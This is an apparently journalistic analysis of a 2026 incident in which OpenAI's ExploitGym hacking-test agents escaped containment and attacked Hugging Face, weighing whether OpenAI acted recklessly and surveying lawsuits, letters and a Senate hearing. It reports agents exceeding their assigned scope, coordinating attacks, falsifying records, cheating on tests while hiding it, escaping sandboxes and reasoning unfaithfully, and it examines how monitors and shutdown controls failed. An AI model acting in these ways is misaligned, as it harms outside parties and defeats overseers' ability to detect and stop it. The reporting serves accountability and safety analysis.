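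False alarms are a particular problem in ExploitGym, where even an agent that follows the rules spends its time planning attacks. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. As an illustration, if there were 20,000 and a monitor wrongly flagged one in a thousand, staff would have received 20 false pages on top of the real ones. A team that gets many false pages learns to dismiss them.

Before the breach, OpenAI had already built a monitor for its other long-running model that could read a whole session and pause it. When OpenAI tested the new safeguards on a small set of past situations in which that model had misbehaved, they caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The monitor relied on a user to decide whether a paused session should continue. An automated test has no user, so OpenAI would have had to adapt the monitor for ExploitGym.

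Such monitoring depends on agents reasoning honestly. Forlini points to research, including work at Anthropic, showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real motives. That was a small problem in July, when the agents wrote frankly about what they were doing. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the records its monitors see. The mismatch between reasoning and motives may be a bigger problem with later models. In his letter, Blumenthal cited reports that OpenAI had made GPT-6 Astra "even less auditable and more prone to deception". On the same day, OpenAI added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) a caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

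Even a perfect alert would not have stopped the agents unless someone then ended the run, and after the June 27 alert nobody did.

### Would production settings have prevented the attack?

OpenAI also reports that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym "can drop over 100x" with the settings its customers use. These include a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions, and a harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. The figure comes from a test OpenAI built after the breach.

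The word "can" suggests a best case, and one passage of the technical report attributes the result to "preliminary experiments". OpenAI is also inconsistent about which harness it tested, naming ChatGPT's in one place and that of Codex, its coding tool, in another. It does not publish the underlying rates or the number of attempts, so outsiders cannot tell how certain the result is.

A hundredfold drop would still be large, reducing the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face to about seven. The real effect could have been greater, because the agents relied on one another's discoveries and seven might never have gotten as far. But one agent is enough to find an exposed password, and OpenAI measured how often agents attack, not how much damage a determined one can do.

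Instructions to stay within bounds should not prevent an agent from attacking its assigned target. OpenAI could therefore probably have used its production prompt in ExploitGym without spoiling the measurement, though it has not published scores that would confirm this. It would still have wanted some tests without the prompt, since an attacker who stole a model would not use it. Agents also don't reliably follow instructions. ExploitGym's instructions already limited agents to the specified flaw, and hundreds of them ignored that limit.

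OpenAI makes a similar claim for auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before the agent takes them. OpenAI says that in early experiments auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested, but it does not say how many records it tested or how it chose them. Automatically blocking the flagged actions could have interrupted the attack without anyone halting the evaluation.

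### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since changed how it responds to severe alerts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. If the alert suggests that an agent has crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Staff therefore no longer need to show that a run is dangerous before they stop it.

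On June 27 this rule should have led to a pause. The responders had confirmed that agents were moving around the network, so they could not have called the alert false. The rule works only if "false positive" means that no agent crossed a boundary, not that the agent belongs to OpenAI. It is also unclear whether the rule would have covered the June alert, because OpenAI describes it for its chain-of-thought monitors and a network security tool raised that alert. The company says it is drawing up similar triggers for security signals.

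The rule also does not specify how much to pause. If the responders had stopped only the run they had traced, the breach would probably have gone ahead in July. On July 19 they could not have paused the right activity within half an hour, because they did not yet know that ExploitGym was responsible. To do that, they would have needed the shutdown tools that OpenAI described to two House Democrats as still in development, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). OpenAI eventually wants systems that stop severe misbehavior without a human decision.

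A faster pause would not have changed the decision of July 7, when the tests were already off and someone approved restarting them. OpenAI's promise of clearer rules about "who can stop a run or approve restarting it" applies to that decision, but the company has not published what the approver must check first. In July, those checks would have had to include whether agents could still write to Artifactory, whether anyone had read the messages in its preserved storage, and whether the monitors were on.

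## Does OpenAI's conduct count as reckless?

Restarting ExploitGym on July 7 was probably negligent. It may also have been reckless under a definition from civil law based on how obvious the danger was. The Model Penal Code's stricter definition requires that someone at OpenAI recognized the danger and went ahead anyway, and no published document shows that anyone did. The case against OpenAI is weaker for June 27 and weakest for late May.

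Hawley made the charge in a letter, not an indictment, so he was free to use "reckless" loosely. The legal definitions are still useful because they show what an accuser would have to prove.

### Careless, negligent and reckless

Carelessness is an everyday word for not paying enough attention. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law of civil wrongs, lists three main factors for judging it: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its possible severity, and the burden of preventing it (quoted in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*). CALI's *Negligence*, a law textbook chapter, explains that courts ask what a reasonable person would have known and done, not what the defendant actually knew. It advises readers to look for a precaution that the defendant could have taken and didn't.

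Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for state criminal laws, a person acts recklessly when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". Disregarding the risk must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. A person who should have been aware of such a risk but wasn't is at most negligent, which is less serious than being reckless.

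The Restatement's definition of recklessness is easier to meet in one respect, because it also covers a person who doesn't know of the risk but knows facts that would make it obvious to anyone else in that position. The precaution must still have been so small a burden, compared with the danger, that failing to take it shows indifference. The definition applies here only by analogy, because it comes from a volume on physical and emotional harm, and Hugging Face mainly suffered stolen data and compromised servers.

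Neither definition makes case outcomes easy to predict. Rapp argues in *The Wreckage of Recklessness* that courts have failed for two hundred years to interpret recklessness precisely.

A risk can also be large without being reckless. Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the Model Penal Code's reporter, who gives the example of a surgeon, who may perform a very dangerous operation if the patient has no safer option. OpenAI also had a proper purpose, since it needed to know how well its models could hack. But unlike the surgeon, OpenAI had safer options, such as turning on its monitors or cutting ExploitGym off from Artifactory.

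### The definitions applied to three dates

The team that saw disallowed internet access in late May knew that a barrier had failed. To be reckless, it would also have had to see a substantial risk to someone, and agents doing office and research tasks did not obviously pose one. That assessment could change if the internet access it saw included the events of May 26, when agents used other people's credentials to write to Hugging Face, because the team would then have seen actual misuse of outsiders' accounts. Letting the matter drop looks careless and possibly negligent, based on what OpenAI has disclosed.

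The on-call staff made a deliberate choice on June 27 when they advised that the run need not stop, but they may have thought that only OpenAI's own network was at risk. A company that takes risks with its own servers may be foolish, but it is not reckless toward others unless it knows that the danger could spread. The Restatement's test is harder on OpenAI, because another security engineer who knew that agents were using Artifactory as a pivot would probably have seen that they might reach the internet, and ending one run would have been only a slight burden.

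OpenAI spent two days repairing Artifactory before the July 7 restart. This helps its case, because people who consciously ignore a risk don't usually try to reduce it. But the repairs also show that somebody knew about the risk, and knowledge is usually the hardest part of recklessness to prove.

The remaining dispute is whether anyone knew that a substantial risk was left after the repairs. If the person who approved the restart sincerely believed that engineers had fixed the problem, that person was not reckless under the *Model Penal Code*, even if the belief was unreasonable. Under the Restatement, recklessness depends on whether the remaining danger was obvious. It was fairly obvious, since agents had just taken over the same software. Waiting would also have been only a slight burden, because the tests were already off.

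Internal records could settle most of these disputes:

| Date | What is in dispute | What would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Whether the team saw a danger to outsiders | Its notes on which internet access it saw, and whom it told |
| June 27 | Whether on-call staff realized that agents could get beyond OpenAI's network | The incident ticket and any messages about why the run could continue |
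| July 7 | Whether the approver knew that a serious risk remained | The approver's name, and what that person had heard about the June alert and the takeover |
| July 7 | Whether the risk was justified | Any discussion of waiting, using monitors or disconnecting Artifactory, and the reasons for not doing so |
| All three | Whether OpenAI fell far below accepted standards | How other AI developers isolated and monitored similar tests in mid-2026 |

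### Whose knowledge counts?

By July 7, various people at OpenAI knew about the internet access in May, the scanning in June, the takeover of Artifactory and the complaints about monitoring. If one person had known all this, the restart would be very hard to defend, but there is no evidence that anyone did.

US courts sometimes treat the combined knowledge of a company's employees as the company's own. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court did so when it upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals. It reasoned that a company should not escape the law by dividing work, and therefore knowledge, among its employees.

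Courts are more reluctant to piece together a guilty state of mind in this way. In 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected a jury instruction in a fraud case against the government contractor Science Applications International Corporation. The instruction would have let jurors find that the company acted knowingly by combining what separate employees knew, even if no single employee knew enough.

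The same distinction is likely to matter here. A court might well combine what OpenAI's employees knew about particular facts, such as the June scanning and the July takeover. Conscious disregard is harder to establish by combining what several people knew, because it means that someone thought about a danger and dismissed it, which three people who each saw a harmless-looking fragment did not do. The Restatement's alternative, knowing facts that make a risk obvious, is easier to apply to a company, though a court could still require that one person knew enough of those facts.

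Whether OpenAI counts as reckless also depends on the rank of the people who knew. The *Model Penal Code* defines a "person" to include a corporation where relevant, but its section on corporate crime generally requires, for serious offenses, that the board or a senior manager authorized the conduct or recklessly tolerated it. What on-call staff understood on June 27 would usually not be enough. It is therefore very important that, by OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board.

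Their ignorance of the June alert is a much weaker defense to negligence. If OpenAI had no reliable way to tell them about it, that was itself a failure of care.

### The best case for Hawley's word

OpenAI had already paused internal access to another model because of a sandbox escape. By July 7, the June alert and the takeover of Artifactory had shown that ExploitGym's isolation was failing too. Someone nevertheless approved the restart, and the company launched the experiments on a large scale with its monitors off.

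Ferzan (2001), in *Opaque Recklessness*, describes people who knowingly do something risky without thinking through the specific harm they might cause. This could describe the restart well, if whoever approved it felt that giving the agents another try was risky but did not consider what they might do. But Ferzan notes that the *Model Penal Code*'s definition of recklessness excludes this state of mind, and that the law would have to expand to include it. Her idea supports Hawley's moral criticism better than it would support a criminal charge.

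The California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI over the breach in November, and its accusations go further than Hawley's. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. It also says OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. Ignoring such signs may be reckless, but missing them is at most negligent. The complaint does not specify which OpenAI did, and the public evidence does not yet settle it.

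### The best case for OpenAI

OpenAI calls the breach the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking on their own initiative, without authorization. It attributes the breach to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, models trained to persist, and messages that drew in other agents. It also says its network controls balanced security and usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time. An engineer in June had no precedent for hundreds of agents planning together.

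The novelty of AI cooperation is a weaker excuse for how OpenAI handled the individual warnings, because security staff can take port scanning or stolen administrator access seriously without understanding how AI agents cooperate.

The repairs are OpenAI's strongest evidence that it was not reckless. They suggest that it responded to the danger it understood but underestimated the danger that remained. That is an error of judgment, which is not reckless under the *Model Penal Code*.

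The objection about hindsight also has a legal basis. Both of the code's definitions depend on the circumstances a person knew about at the time. A court would therefore have to set aside what OpenAI learned in August from millions of transcripts, but it could still consider the takeover that OpenAI's responders had already found in July.

OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri also said in November that California's lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI's conduct would be harder to call a gross deviation if its competitors tested hacking agents in much the same way. But common practice is not a complete defense to negligence, since a whole industry can be careless. Even if competitors ran similar tests, they might not have restarted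 them two days after finding a takeover.

### Did any rule require OpenAI to stop?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, comes closest. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, the April 2025 version requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The policy can apply to models that OpenAI uses only internally. A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal.

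OpenAI has not said that IM1 was at that level. After the breach, though, it wrote that the incident showed agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is close to the framework's description. The incident differed from that description in that hundreds of agents worked together and some of the credentials they used were already public. On July 7, nobody could have known about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI knew then of one previously unknown flaw that its agents had exploited, which would not by itself put a model at Critical. The rule also depends on tests such as ExploitGym to show when a model has reached Critical, so it offers little protection against an accident during the test.

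OpenAI's incident procedures did not clearly require a stop either. The company began writing specific triggers for escalating attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorized coordination between agents only after the breach. It is also adding thresholds for intervening during training. If no earlier rule covered these behaviors, the staff on June 27 may not have broken any rules. That is a better defense for the staff than for the company, which chose to run these tests without such a rule.

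California's complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If the state proves that one of those policies required a pause in testing, the case for recklessness would be much stronger, because someone would have overridden a known safety rule or not bothered to check it.

California also has a law on advanced AI, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which must cover catastrophic risks from models used only inside the company. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law contains no general duty to stop a test.

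The early warnings may not have been reportable under SB 53. Most of the law's categories of incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such deception, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. ExploitGym was meant to elicit hacking, not deception, so agents that falsified their records might qualify, but they did so after the restart. Even if the takeover OpenAI discovered on July 5 had been reportable, a 15-day deadline would have fallen on July 20, a week after Hugging Face shut the agents out.

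The European Union's AI Act also requires incident reporting. As The Next Web explains, Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and to secure those models and the infrastructure they run on. These duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with IM1. They could still apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling. The security duty might have required better isolation for that model, but neither duty requires a developer to stop testing after an escape.

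OpenAI accepted binding security commitments when California cleared its restructuring in 2025, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. The commitments included a committee that reviews the safety of each model. They might have added a further check, but nothing published suggests that OpenAI had to ask this committee before restarting an internal test.

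The rules mostly concerned telling regulators what had happened or making models safe enough to release, so OpenAI could apparently restart the tests without breaking any rules. It may still have been reckless, since a person can take an outrageous risk that no specific rule forbids.

### Ohm's testimony on liability

At a hearing of Hawley's subcommittee on September 30, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that companies might already be liable under state negligence and product-liability law, or under laws against unfair or deceptive practices (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). None of these laws necessarily requires proof that a company was reckless.

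Criminal law is harder to apply, Ohm said, because it traditionally depends on proving what a human intended. The main federal hacking law, for example, punishes people who recklessly cause damage only if they intentionally accessed the computer without authorization. No one has shown that anybody at OpenAI intended to access Hugging Face's servers.

Ohm urged lawmakers to consider strict liability for cases in which AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. The breach of Hugging Face probably would not qualify, since nobody was hurt and a platform for sharing AI models is not obviously critical infrastructure.

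At the same hearing, Hawley suggested a broader principle: "if you break it, you pay for it." Taken literally, that is also strict liability. OpenAI would owe Hugging Face compensation even if it had tested its agents with great care, so Hawley would not need to show recklessness.

### The LASST lawsuit

The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's computer-crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone else to access it. LASST also alleges that OpenAI took data and introduced a "computer contaminant" into Hugging Face's systems. It is asking for a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's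 systems without permission, but not for damages.

The group anticipates the objection that the agents, not the company, did the hacking. A California law in force since January bars developers and users of AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledges that the breach was serious.

LASST's accusation overlaps with Hawley's. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST argues that OpenAI failed to rein in hundreds of agents that it knew were running amok. If LASST means the agents that attacked Hugging Face, its claim goes beyond the public evidence, which shows only that staff saw other misbehavior before the breach.

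A court could decide the case without considering whether OpenAI should have stopped its tests. It might first ask whether LASST can sue, since the computer-crime law itself gives the right to sue to owners and lessees of affected systems, and the hacked company was Hugging Face. If the case goes ahead, the main question will be whether OpenAI knowingly accessed or caused access to those systems. The law on autonomous AI removes one possible defense, but LASST would still have to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly.

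Agents had recognized that the attack was outside their task, and LASST might argue that this knowledge counts as OpenAI's. Courts routinely attribute employees' knowledge to their employer, but they have no settled rule for doing so with software. If a judge accepted the argument, OpenAI could lose because of what its agents understood on July 11, even if every employee had behaved reasonably on June 27 and July 7. If the judge rejected it, OpenAI could win because no human knew about the access, even if the restart was reckless.

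The suit could still produce evidence about recklessness. If it goes far enough for LASST to demand internal documents, those documents might include the June 27 ticket or the approval to restart the tests.

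## What has OpenAI told Congress in reply?

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that OpenAI answered the 16 questions in Hawley's letter, or that the Senate subpoenaed the company for answers. OpenAI's fullest known reply to lawmakers went to House Democrats on August 31, nine days before Hawley wrote. In published accounts of that reply, OpenAI does not explain why its hacking tests continued after June 27 or restarted on July 7.

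OpenAI may have answered Hawley privately, since neither side has to publish a reply. Other exchanges with Congress have been private. A July 31 letter released by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked Altman for a briefing on the breach. The Next Web reports that Senator Bernie Sanders convened a private Senate briefing for September 16, with speakers including a researcher who had investigated the incident. Some lawmakers may therefore know more than the public does.

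### The August 31 reply to House Democrats

On August 10, Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui and 27 other House Democrats sent Altman 23 questions and asked him to release the logs of the incident. Several questions in their letter (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) came close to the charge Hawley later made. The representatives asked when OpenAI could have halted the incident and what that would have required. They also asked whether anyone had warned the company, whether staff had followed its rules for escalating incidents to leadership, and when OpenAI first learned that its models could get around sandboxes.

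OpenAI replied a week after the August 24 deadline. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient in a response dated September 2. He said OpenAI mostly referred him to material that was already public: its Black Hat talk, its blog post, the METR and Redwood research, and technical reports from Hugging Face and JFrog. OpenAI did not release the logs.

In the most prominent part of its reply, OpenAI told the lawmakers that it was building automated shutdown capabilities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). OpenAI's technical report had already described that work, and the plan does not explain why staff left a run going in June.

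Casar says the reply revealed "significant security errors" in sandboxing, both by OpenAI and in the outside software it used. He does not specify which errors OpenAI admitted.

The detail most relevant to Hawley's charge is a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026". Casar cites the footnote in his complaint that OpenAI would not say how often its models had reached the internet without permission. The mention of evaluations matters because the May warning signs whose source OpenAI has given came from training and other research. If agents were also escaping during tests in May, OpenAI had earlier and more direct evidence that its test environments were unsafe. But the footnote could refer only to training in May and the ExploitGym takeover of Artifactory in June, both of which OpenAI had already disclosed.

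Casar did not list the questions about a possible halt and internal escalation rules among those OpenAI had failed to answer, so OpenAI may have answered them. But he presented the list as incomplete, and neither he nor The Next Web reports an answer.

### What Casar still wanted to know

In his September 2 letter, Casar wrote that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, and that "in each case, evaluations were allowed to continue." He is right about June 27, but after July 5 OpenAI paused at least some evaluations and then approved a restart, a more active decision than his wording suggests.

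Casar also asked again about monitoring systems that were reportedly disconnected during earlier tests. Reuters reported such cases in July, and Casar says no OpenAI document confirms or denies them. It is unclear whether agents or staff disconnected the monitors. Either way, if OpenAI's managers knew about the disconnections before July 7, they had another reason to check that monitoring was working before restarting ExploitGym.

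He also asked how OpenAI had classified the models under its *Preparedness Framework*, when, and who made the decision. Only a "Critical" rating would have required OpenAI to halt work on IM1. The August letter from Casar's office said that in February OpenAI released a model it rated high-risk for cybersecurity without some of the safeguards its framework prescribed. OpenAI justified this by arguing that the model could not act autonomously over long periods. That argument would have been hard to make for IM1, since OpenAI let IM1 agents run for days.

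Casar's main complaint was about the logs. They would help outsiders check what the agents did, including in May and June, a period METR's investigators largely could not see. But the logs might not show what staff thought when they let a run continue.

Casar had also sent Anthropic similar questions about its own security lapses. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), he complains that Anthropic withheld its logs, as OpenAI had, and did not fully answer most of his questions. He gave both companies until September 15 to respond. No further reply from OpenAI appears to be public.

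### Blumenthal's questions about earlier escapes

Senator Richard Blumenthal asked OpenAI to list every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and done something unauthorized. In his letter (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026), he cited an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while."

If the employee is right, OpenAI can less easily claim that the breach surprised it. But the quoted phrase "related incidents" could mean either agents breaking out of sandboxes or the routine cheating that OpenAI says is common in training. A dated list of the incidents would show how many serious escapes the company knew about when it restarted its tests.

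Blumenthal also asked when OpenAI learned that its agents were communicating through outside websites. A clear answer would show whether anyone at the company knew about the German wiki before July 7.

Hawley also asked when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which advises the company's board, learned of the breaches, and whether OpenAI had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. If the committee had heard about the May or June warning signs, the case against OpenAI would no longer depend on what junior staff knew.

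If OpenAI answered Blumenthal, neither side appears to have published the answer.

### The September 30 hearing

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents the day before his deadline. Hawley said he had invited Altman and that Altman had declined. OpenAI said it received the invitation five days before the hearing, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The company also said it had held "dozens of meetings" with members of both parties in recent weeks and looked forward to working with Hawley on legislation.

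Five days is short notice for a chief executive, but OpenAI offered no other date or witness in the statement Roll Call quotes. The senators therefore could not question anyone who took part in OpenAI's decisions in June or July.

Chris Painter, the president of METR, knew the most about the breach. According to Liu, he told the senators that hacking Hugging Face was "just an offshoot of this much more ambitious goal" of cheating on the tests and hiding it. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), he stressed that policymakers need reliable information about "what we have actually observed from AI systems". *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that he also called for companies to disclose more about their models' abilities and about incidents.

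In the accounts by Liu, Roll Call and the privacy association IAPP, no witness discusses whether OpenAI should have stopped its tests. The limits on METR's investigation would have made it hard for Painter to do so.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, called recent incidents "our warning shots". LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Hobbhahn wants the law to require embedded evaluations, in which independent researchers work inside a company with the same access as employees. An embedded researcher might have recognized the message board in late May and told someone outside the team that saw it. That would have helped only if the researcher had the authority to alert senior staff or a regulator.

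Hobbhahn also warned that reading agents' reasoning may become less useful. Senator Ruben Gallego asked how long before AI systems communicated in ways humans could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied, explaining that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, wanted a rule requiring companies to disclose incident logs to third parties. Such a rule would have given Casar's request legal force, at least if Congress or an agency counted as a third party. In his opening remarks (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*), Kokotajlo (2026) predicted that companies that automate their research will run swarms of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. He said people will then depend on AI systems to explain what is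 happening, as METR's investigators already did with the July transcripts.

The senators argued about whether to slow AI development across the country. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican. Gallego doubted that China, which tightly controls its internet, would let rogue agents operate unchecked. But keeping one hacking test off for a few days in July would have had almost no effect on competition with China.

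Hawley used the hearing to promote a bill that he and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, plan to introduce. Roll Call reports that it would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The July 7 restart does not fit neatly into either category. OpenAI both designed and used IM1, but a court might not consider an internal test to be deployment.

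### Four questions without answers

OpenAI has not named anyone who saw the warning signs or let the tests continue, partly because the House Democrats and Blumenthal did not ask for names. The House Democrats wrote their questions 16 days before OpenAI disclosed the late-May sighting and the June 27 advice. Casar followed up and Blumenthal wrote his letter after the disclosure, but neither asked who approved the restart.

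| Question | What OpenAI has disclosed | Closest question from House Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Who saw the misbehavior in late May? | An unnamed internal team | When did OpenAI first learn that its models could get around sandboxes? |
| Whom did that team tell? | Leaders of the July response did not know about the message board | Did staff follow the rules for escalating incidents to leadership? |
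| Who advised against stopping the run on June 27? | Unnamed on-call staff | When could OpenAI have halted the incident? |
| Who approved the July 7 restart? | No name or rank | On what basis did OpenAI resume training after the breach? |

The last pair in the table concerns two different restarts. The House Democrats asked about training that OpenAI paused after discovering the breach, because they did not yet know how its hacking tests had resumed before then. Hawley's demand for the reasoning behind OpenAI leaders' decisions comes closer to addressing the restart of the hacking tests, but only if leaders decided to restart them.

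### State subpoenas

A senator's letter is a request, not a legal order like a subpoena, so a company that ignores it mainly risks bad publicity. A company can challenge a subpoena or withhold privileged material, such as confidential legal advice, but a court can enforce the subpoena and punish a company that still refuses to comply.

Fifteen state attorneys general, including those of Texas, Florida and Hawley's home state of Missouri, wrote to OpenAI on August 3, telling it to preserve its records and protect whistleblowers (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They also asked it to stop all internal tests that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them safely. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs two weeks earlier, but this request was broader.

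Alabama went further with a subpoena, which Attorney General Steve Marshall announced on August 24. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) orders OpenAI to identify every employee involved in the testing that led to the breach, and everyone who has raised a concern about the safety of any model testing. It also demands all material on how OpenAI discovered the intrusion. The answers could name the on-call staff and whoever approved the restart. They might not name the late-May team, which may have been watching training rather than testing, though Alabama also asked for records of other unauthorized intrusions by OpenAI's agents.

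If OpenAI claims a document is privileged, Alabama requires it to list the document's author, recipients, date and subject. Even a list of withheld messages could therefore help show who told whom about the agents.

OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans responded to the subpoena by promising to share a technical report with government authorities, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. The report OpenAI published on August 26 does not contain the names Alabama wants.

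CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the state's attorney general also subpoenaed the company after a series of incidents with its models. The attorney general then sued OpenAI in November. If the lawsuit proceeds, the state can demand documents and question employees under oath. Some of that evidence may become public in court filings, whereas states often keep evidence from investigations confidential.

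A separate subpoena from 42 states is less likely to help. It concerns ChatGPT's advertising, handling of personal data, and treatment of children and older people, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*.

Two experts quoted by Common Dreams argue that the country needs a federal body that can investigate serious AI incidents and compel documents and testimony. They say that, as far as they know, everyone who has examined the Hugging Face breach did so with OpenAI's consent. State attorneys general can obtain records without that consent, but they would probably need outside technical help to interpret the agents' transcripts, and much less help to read an incident ticket from June 27.
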